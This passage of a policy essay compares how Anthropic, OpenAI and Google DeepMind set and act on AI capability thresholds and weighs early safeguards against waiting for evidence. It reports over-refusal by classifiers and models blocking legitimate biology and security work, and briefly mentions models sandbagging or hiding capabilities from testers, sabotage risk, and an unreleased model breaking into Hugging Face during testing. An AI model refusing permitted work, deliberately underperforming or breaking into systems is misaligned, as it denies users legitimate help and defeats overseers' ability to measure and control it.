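OpenAI has since described this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. According to the document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document names no models, but ChatGPT agent fits the description. OpenAI presents this caution as an example of past conduct and does not promise to repeat it. The document also warns that some tests can help to rule a capability out, but that a high score on them doesn't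 establish that the capability is present. Such tests are therefore of little use under a rule-in standard.

A strict rule-in standard would imply an unusual view of how bad each error is. A developer that waited to raise the alarm until it was 80% sure a model had the capability would in effect treat a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss.

Anthropic's current policy no longer says to treat a model as dangerous when its status is unresolved. The company now promises to publish its reasoning and to discuss whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold. It has also moved the burden of proof from capability to harm. It recommends that, across the industry, a developer whose model reaches the first threshold should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could meet that standard even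 with a very capable model if its safeguards were very good.

Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the standard of proof for the first threshold now makes little practical difference to the company. This resembles the earlier case where the base rate is so high that the developer should apply safeguards whatever the test result.

The standard still matters for the second threshold. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 met the first chemical and biological threshold but not the second, and it applied safeguards for both. If the finding is correct, the safeguards for the second threshold are a false alarm the company knowingly chose. That false alarm may have been fairly cheap, because the policy's plan for the second threshold is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, which should cost less than building classifiers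 from scratch. The cost-ratio rule justifies acting on weaker evidence when a false alarm costs less.

### Safety buffers

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, had a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to design its tests to trigger an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

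The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that the developer would have another chance to catch a model that narrowly passed before it became dangerous. Let *E* be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A model that narrowly passes has just under *E*/6, and by the next test it can have grown fourfold, to about two thirds of *E*. With a threefold buffer, it could have reached 4*E*/3 by then.

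A buffer can also be converted into time. In an example in its 2026 policy, Anthropic assumes effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer gives about ten months' notice. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute growing 81-fold a year, the notice would shrink to five months. Any alarm inside the buffer is false by definition, because the model doesn't yet have the capability. The developer accepts those false alarms to gain time to prepare.

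In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict a model's future abilities with confidence. In October 2024 the company replaced the margin with informal forecasts. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, out of concern that they could miss new risks (missed alarms) or be too conservative (false alarms).

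The same revision removed an alarm that Anthropic had come to regard as too sensitive. Under the earlier policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level originally set, did not call for ASL-3 protections, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing instead.

Google DeepMind creates a buffer by setting the alert thresholds for its "early-warning evaluations" below its Critical Capability Levels. An alert is supposed to be triggered when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert thresholds.

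Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in 2025. The alert concerned the critical level for models that could significantly assist with high-impact cyberattacks, cutting the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that the model had not reached that level but that a revised version might within the next few months, and it accelerated its work on safeguards. The alert was not a false alarm about the capability, because Google did not treat the level as reached. The response was also less burdensome than applying the full safeguards at once.

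Version 3.1 of Google's framework added another early tier, "Tracked Capability Levels," in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated April 2026). According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical. Google also applies some safeguards before models reach a critical level, as a normal part of development.

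OpenAI has no numerical buffer either. It treats each round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's options include using a conservative upper estimate of its true score. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

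### How often and how hard developers test

Even a perfect test can raise the alarm late if a developer runs it too rarely. If tests are six months apart and a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time between them, the alarm will be three months late on average, unless the developer has a buffer. With tests every three months, the average delay is six weeks.

In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six. Its 2025 policy called for full testing when a model's effective compute had increased fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced its teams to test frequently when they could have been improving their methods, and it admitted that it had completed one round three days late. The longer interval gave teams time to improve their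 tests, but it could also mean a longer delay before testing. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month trigger would usually have come first.

Version 3.4 has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models and the safeguards against them, every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A slow determination therefore delays publication.

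OpenAI's framework applies mainly at deployment. It covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. OpenAI can also choose to test a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk before release.

OpenAI tests in two stages. It first runs automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", and chooses in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, questioning by human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation. If the model scores below the chosen levels on the automated tests, the group may clear it without a deep dive.

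Suppose the automated tests flag 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and the deep dive flags 90% and 10%, respectively. If the two stages make independent errors and the alarm sounds only when both flag a model, the combined sensitivity is 86% (0.95 × 0.90) and the combined false alarm rate is 3% (0.30 × 0.10). The second stage removes nine out of ten false alarms from the first, but it cannot catch dangerous models that the first stage missed, so the first stage needs a low cut-off. Sounding the alarm when a deep dive is inconclusive, as OpenAI's rule-out practice would suggest, raises sensitivity but also causes more false alarms.

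An alarm's sensitivity also depends on how hard testers work to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI tests with the model's most capable settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it should also test what fine-tuning could add. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly assumed that attackers might bypass a model's safety training or steal its weights.

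Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the resulting risk low. Its current policy commits it to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but leaves the choice of tests open, because the company believes it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold.

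### Who decides

All three companies make the decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. In 2025 they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some board members, before a release. Under version 3.4 of the policy, they inform both promptly after approving a Risk Report.

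The board and the trust must now approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Outside review is compulsory only in limited cases, including when the trust asks for it. Anthropic says it is working towards wider outside review, and notes that no well-established organisations exist to do it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Either one also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. Google's framework gives the task to internal governance bodies. Under the version in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off its alert, these bodies reviewed and approved the company's response plan.

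In each case the decision-makers work for the company that would bear much of the loss from a false alarm, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a miss. Koessler and colleagues gave this reason for preferring that regulators set risk limits. It doesn't prove that the companies set their alarms too high, and the precautionary decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are evidence against it. But outsiders can't hold a company to such decisions if its policy depends on its executives' judgement.

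The staff who prepare the evidence matter too. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What follows an alarm

The burden of a false alarm depends largely on the response it triggers. Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending dangerous topics to a weaker model. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train a comparable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic's original policy had also committed the company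 to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic no longer believes that one company can keep the overall risk low while others press ahead. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but it remains free to pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

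At OpenAI's High level, a model needs strong safeguards against misuse before release and strong security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. A false Critical alarm therefore does much more harm than a false High alarm. The cost-ratio rule would justify requiring more evidence before classifying a model as Critical, unless the harm from a missed alarm rises by at least as much.

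OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. This clause affects the benefit of an alarm as well as its burden, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can use another.

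OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced compulsory monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% extra computing power. This is one of the few published figures for how much computing power a response to an alarm takes.

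OpenAI's rewrite of its framework seems to be unfinished. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The April 2025 document still appears to be OpenAI's current text on capability thresholds.

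### What the law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks laid the groundwork for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws require some developers to have thresholds but let the developers decide where to set them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code gives no number for this margin but requires it to be "appropriate" and to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people bypass. The Code comes closest to addressing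 error rates by listing the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same language. The company promises "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule this out. It also reconsiders every six months whether the risk reports for its most capable models need updating.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify what level of capability should count as dangerous or how sure a developer has to be. Because the state can fine a developer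 for breaking its own framework, a company may have a reason to publish loose thresholds and use stricter ones internally.

A lower legal definition of catastrophe doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier alarm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the Californian figures. Yet the second tier for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's legal framework matches the High level in the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, so the same capability triggers the stronger safeguards in both.

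### The frameworks compared

| | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard of proof** | Rule-out: safeguards apply unless the model is "sufficiently far away" | Published reasoning about whether a model has crossed; ASL-3 protections stay in place | Holistic judgement; has used a rule-out standard in unclear cases | Early-warning tests followed by an overall risk assessment |
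| **Safety buffer** | Informal forecasts, after dropping a sixfold margin | No stated margin | Test results treated as a lower bound; unquantified safety margins | Alert thresholds below critical levels; Tracked Capability Levels since April 2026 |
| **Testing** | Full tests after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | Automated tests before deployment, then deep dives if needed | Repeated tests meant to give warning before a critical level |
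| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people; board and trust must also approve in some cases | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |
| **What follows an alarm** | ASL-3 safeguards, or temporary equivalents; otherwise withdrawal or a pause in training | ASL-3 protections maintained or extended; commitments to delay only in certain situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tracked level: proportionate assessment and mitigation. Critical level: the most rigorous governance and mitigation |

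## The case for triggering safeguards early

Supporters of early alarms want safeguards to apply as soon as a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI acted on this view when it released ChatGPT agent with comprehensive safeguards, although the danger was unproven. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them (Fortune, 2025).

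The argument for a rule-out standard has four premises:

1. A missed alarm could lead to enormous harm, some of it irreversible.
2. A false alarm does limited harm, because the developer can lift safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.
3. A test reveals only the abilities that testers managed to bring out, so a model that passes may still be dangerous.
4. The developer gains from concluding that its model is below the threshold, and it holds most of the evidence.

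The conclusion is that developers should follow a rule-out standard and carry the burden of proof.

The case for triggering safeguards early depends mostly on the claim that a false alarm does limited harm. Few people deny that a biological attack would be terrible or that tests miss things. But a developer who doubts a test result could be wrong in either direction, so doubt is a reason to trigger safeguards only if a missed alarm is much worse than a false one. For any given danger, that depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how long they stay in place.

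### Harm that nobody can undo

In most engineering projects, people can estimate the worst that could happen. A bridge collapse, for example, will not kill a billion people. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the possible harm from frontier AI has no such limit, since its leading developers themselves discuss human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of disaster from AI more capable than people, published the essay in a series where contributors give their own views.

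The case for triggering safeguards early can rest on harms that are limited but irreversible, such as an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. It doesn't need to assume that the possible loss is practically unlimited. If the loss were unlimited, no test result could justify leaving the safeguards off.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. If a company discovers a missed alarm in a model that runs on its own servers, it can withdraw the model to prevent further misuse. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, and can train the model further to remove its safeguards or add abilities. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend a wide safety margin for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, such as setting the threshold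 halfway to the level of a human expert.

The case for early safeguards is weaker where defenders can repair the damage or adapt quickly. Raman and colleagues, writing for a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, note that software patches are often cheaper and faster than new physical defences against biological weapons. They suggest that a firm line may be appropriate earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

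### What a passed test leaves open

Collman and colleagues write, "Evaluations offer a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper bound." A model that fails to solve a problem may be able to solve it with a better prompt. Asking models to reason step by step, for instance, brought out abilities that people had thought the models lacked. A model might also underperform on purpose, and testers may have only a short time to detect a capability before models learn to hide it.

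Developers can add to the problem if they recheck only positive results, because this removes false alarms but leaves misses in place. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could investigate a positive result further and overrule it, but Collman and colleagues saw no means for it to detect false negatives. They conclude that a developer in this position should make "highly conservative" decisions. They also want developers to publish the chance that a test will miss a crossed threshold, and the false alarm rate they would accept to reduce that chance. Together these figures would amount to an operating point, which none of the frameworks described above publishes.

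Their review predates OpenAI's current framework, which does treat test results as a lower bound. The fact that a score is a lower bound also can't justify an alarm by itself, or every model would set one off. A model that fails elementary biology questions probably lacks a virologist's skills, so the developer still has to judge how far the model's real ability might exceed its score.

Raman and colleagues describe one way to allow for chance in the results. A developer can compare the threshold with the upper end of the plausible range for uplift instead of the best estimate. The choice would have mattered for Claude Opus 4, whose estimated uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. If the true average for people with only the internet was 20% instead of the 25% they scored, which is well within the margin of error, the uplift would have been 3.15. When the range includes the threshold,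 Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's experience supports the worry about incentives. According to GovAI, the company rewrote its policy partly because the cost of reaching the higher thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare them reached. Collman and colleagues suspect that frontier developers in general face this pressure, because an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and might lead policymakers to ask whether such companies should exist at all.

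Several proposals would require developers to prove safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would make them present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by regulators. A California bill cited in *Safety Cases* (2024) would have put a rule-out standard into law by calling for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities".

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument", in which a developer claims that its system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this into claims about specific dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the system falls short of each. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

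Someone also has to judge the proof, and Anthropic judged its own under its 2025 policy. A developer with a motive to find no danger has the same motive to accept its own proof.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety. They found it "chilling" that Google alone had set its threshold for cyberattacks and decided whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set thresholds as well as check them.

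### How far supporters would go

Among those who favor triggering safeguards early, developers who invoke precaution commit to the least. In June 2025 OpenAI said that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology and was already preparing safeguards. A month later it placed ChatGPT agent in that category and called the decision a "precautionary approach". *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. But being cautious about one model doesn't commit a company to being as cautious about the next.

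Raman and colleagues argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, at the point where a model substantially increases risk, to leave some margin before the increase becomes severe. For weapons of mass destruction, a model would cross the threshold if it were substantially more useful than internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals. Novices might still be unable to obtain the materials, but Raman and colleagues would not count on that obstacle without reliable estimates of how well it works.

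They also limit how sensitive the alarm should be. A 10% improvement in accuracy alone, for example, might be detectable without being substantial. It should prompt more testing, but developers shouldn't have to treat every measurable improvement as intolerable, because that would give them a reason to stop looking. Some thresholds call only for stronger risk management, not a halt. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, by the same researchers, adds that a developer's plans must include the option of refusing to release a model.

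Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, and they expect honest estimates to show that continued scaling is reckless. They do not believe engineers at AI companies can build adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and pursues goals they did not intend. So an early alarm followed by better classifiers would not satisfy them.

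*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would largely replace capability tests for the biggest models with a worldwide ban on training any model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, except at a single international institution. That limit is a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. Companies training somewhat smaller models would first have to provide evidence of safety.

Miotti also objects that under company frameworks, AI counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. That description fits a rule-in standard, but not Anthropic's 2025 policy.

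### The alarm that never goes silent

As models improve, developers may become unable to satisfy a rule-out standard for any new model. Anthropic described something close to this in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", though it could not make a strong argument that they were high either. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

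The same difficulty arose outside biology. In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

An alarm that sounds for every model has perfect sensitivity and a 100% false alarm rate. Its positive predictive value equals the base rate, so it gives outsiders no information about any particular model. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its uncertainty made the case weak.

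Supporters of early safeguards can reply that safeguards protect people even when the alarm does not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and that safeguarding every model makes sense once dangerous ones are common enough. Anthropic later judged that its newest model did have the biological capability, which also suggests that keeping the safeguards was sensible, even if the original alarm was false.

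A developer can also keep the standard meaningful by changing what it has to prove, so that even a very capable model could pass or fail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends this for the risk that AI systems might sabotage their assigned work. At first, a developer's case for safety could rely heavily on what its models cannot do. "As risk becomes harder to rule out", the case would probably depend more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the models behave.

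Anthropic had already begun to rely less on deciding whether a model had reached a capability threshold. It had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had not declared that the model had reached the threshold.

Both replies are more convincing when the response to an alarm is not too burdensome. If the response is to stop development, an alarm that nobody can turn off becomes a permanent ban. Miotti might welcome that for the largest models, but most supporters of early safeguards are asking for much less. A rule-out standard is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for classifiers than for the halt that OpenAI requires at its Critical level.

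### Safeguards that stay in place

The promise to lift unnecessary safeguards can also be hard to keep. If a developer applied them because it could not show that a capability was absent, it will need the evidence it lacked to justify removing them. And it would take the blame if something went wrong afterwards.

In 2025, Anthropic left open the possibility of removing Claude Opus 4's protections. By July 2026, it was promising to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". Its models had become more capable in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that safeguards are hard to lift, but it also isn't an example of a developer lifting them.

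Whether to trigger safeguards can depend on how long they will stay in place. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do one unit of harm for every three months they remain, and a missed alarm does 50 units. If the developer will remove the safeguards after three months, it should trigger them when the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. If they will stay for five years, a false alarm does 20 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 29%.

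A developer can narrow its safeguards without removing them, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted organisations a less restricted model. Triggering safeguards early can also give a developer useful practice. Anthropic said that acting early with Claude Opus 4 allowed it to develop, test and refine its protections before it needed them.

Supporters can also argue that safeguards are a small enough burden to keep indefinitely, rather than promising to remove them later. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had been able to apply its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That assessment doesn't cover the burden on researchers whose legitimate questions the classifiers block.

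## The case for waiting for positive evidence

Some scientists whose questions the classifiers block think developers should have to show that a model is dangerous before restricting it. An anonymous biologist made this case in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The biologist argues that all technology can do harm as well as good, so "the burden of proof lies rightfully upon the claimant" to show that a new one is unusually dangerous. Companies generally build products to satisfy customers, and few of these products are dangerous enough to restrict in advance. AI and biology also advance gradually, which leaves time for a measured response.

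The biologist was writing mainly about government regulation, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own thresholds. The argument is, in effect, that the base rate is low and a late alarm does limited harm. Supporters of a rule-in standard also need to show that false alarms are expensive, and there are some figures on this.

### What unnecessary safeguards cost

Classifiers place a small and shrinking burden on ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers against weapons misuse refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computing power used. Their replacement flags 0.05%. It runs a lightweight detector on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. The new system uses a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design,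 which used about 50% more than the older type. If the older type added 23%, the new one adds a little under 1%.

Experts face more false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry exam but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to fool.

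*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models respond when asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7% of the harmless ones and 76% of the toxins. In the two-curve picture, the centres of the curves are about 1.3 standard deviations apart for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8, so most of the difference between the models comes from Opus 4.8's better discrimination rather than a different cut-off. But a refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised a hazard.

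LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that refusals tended to follow the wording of a request. A model might refuse a legitimate task that contained suspicious keywords and miss a hazard hidden in a protein file, in which case blocking the scientist provides very little protection. However, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that almost every model answered almost every harmless biology question, and even the lowest scorer answered 75%.

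Fable 5 was a deliberate exception to that pattern. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knew the launch restrictions would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead of being refused. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

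Security workers faced similar limits because they send many of the same queries as attackers. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards only for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

A developer can also reduce false positives by hiding its safeguards. Users can't probe safeguards they can't see, so the developer can target those safeguards more narrowly. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 for some requests outside biology and cybersecurity. Within days it apologised and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

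Safeguards during training can burden a developer much more than classifiers do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the models it watches, though this varies a good deal from one job to another. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

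Those figures show what OpenAI's response cost, but OpenAI was reacting to the actual break-in at Hugging Face as well as to an alarm about Astra. A developer that took the same steps because of a false alarm would still pay about as much.

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of the advantage that false alarms give to less careful rivals. Developers evidently worry about it. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. The anonymous biologist thinks that, because Chinese models exist, American restrictions would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. If so, the restrictions would burden legitimate users without delaying attackers for long.

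A developer's warning can also prompt responses that the developer doesn't control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the model went offline for a time. The biologist thinks Anthropic partly caused this by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons and calling for the government to have the power to block models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects to restrictions by both the company and the government. It argues that limiting access concentrates control in a few companies, while officials and industry leaders underfund measures that would help society withstand cyberattacks.

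### Knowledge and capability

A model can contain detailed information about pathogens without enabling anyone to make one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accepts that "informational uplift alone may not be sufficient", since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends considering the whole supply chain for a weapon, including existing non-AI protections. Some developers build this into their thresholds. Amazon's is met only if a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and one of Meta's only if a model would let small groups consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

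The Forum treats a model's ability to help non-experts as a reason for further assessment or safeguards, and says a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has that ability. It doesn't conclude that developers should ignore what a model knows. The best evidence for the gap between knowledge and capability is the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI didn't clearly help novices complete the core procedures.

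Anthropic replies that the material obstacles are shrinking. DNA synthesis has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised reagent kits, and basic molecular biology equipment is easy to obtain. A test of knowledge may therefore overstate today's danger but still be a reasonable guide to the danger in a few years.

The biologist argues more broadly that even a superhuman intelligence could not reason its way to an ideal drug, because it would have to learn from slow experiments on living systems. The same would apply to somebody designing a new pathogen. But if experiments are the bottleneck, blocking a drug researcher's questions for a few months also does less harm than the biologist suggests. The two claims are most compatible when applied to novices, who have no laboratory, while a professional with one could turn good advice into results. The argument is therefore weaker against thresholds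 for helping skilled teams. It also has little force when the concern is reproducing a known pathogen, which requires less discovery.

### Have developers cried wolf?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI, a respected laboratory, was endangering the field's habit of open publication. OpenAI released increasingly large versions from May and the full model in November.

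According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never occurred, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, although it might set a useful precedent.

GPT-2 is the closest thing to a demonstrated false alarm. The feared harm didn't follow even after OpenAI let anyone download the full model, which is stronger evidence than the absence of harm usually provides. But OpenAI had not defined a capability threshold, so nobody can say exactly what the model would have had to do to justify the alarm.

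In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's own interests. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and was criticizing the company's motives and its influence on state laws. His criticism is not evidence about whether Claude Opus 4 had the biological capability that Anthropic could not rule out five months earlier.

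In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that testers had turned off a protection called sandboxing, which made the task easier than a real attack. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that it was only incrementally better than other recent models.

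Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools, and that it had avoided independent evaluation by withholding the model. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that the 244-page system card gave no count of the vulnerabilities Anthropic was advertising.

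Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of a similar model with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" as with GPT-2, by some of the same people. Clark and two other founders of Anthropic had worked on the 2019 GPT-2 announcement.

The release doesn't show that the April alarm was false. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this kind to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and it kept the cybersecurity safeguards in place for most users. An if-then policy is supposed to lead to a model's release after safeguards are added.

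There is also good evidence that the capability was real. In one test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected the caution to be justified this time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until "the world switched" about a month earlier. He was describing AI tools in general, so his account supports the warning about hacking but also Marcus's point that Mythos was not unique.

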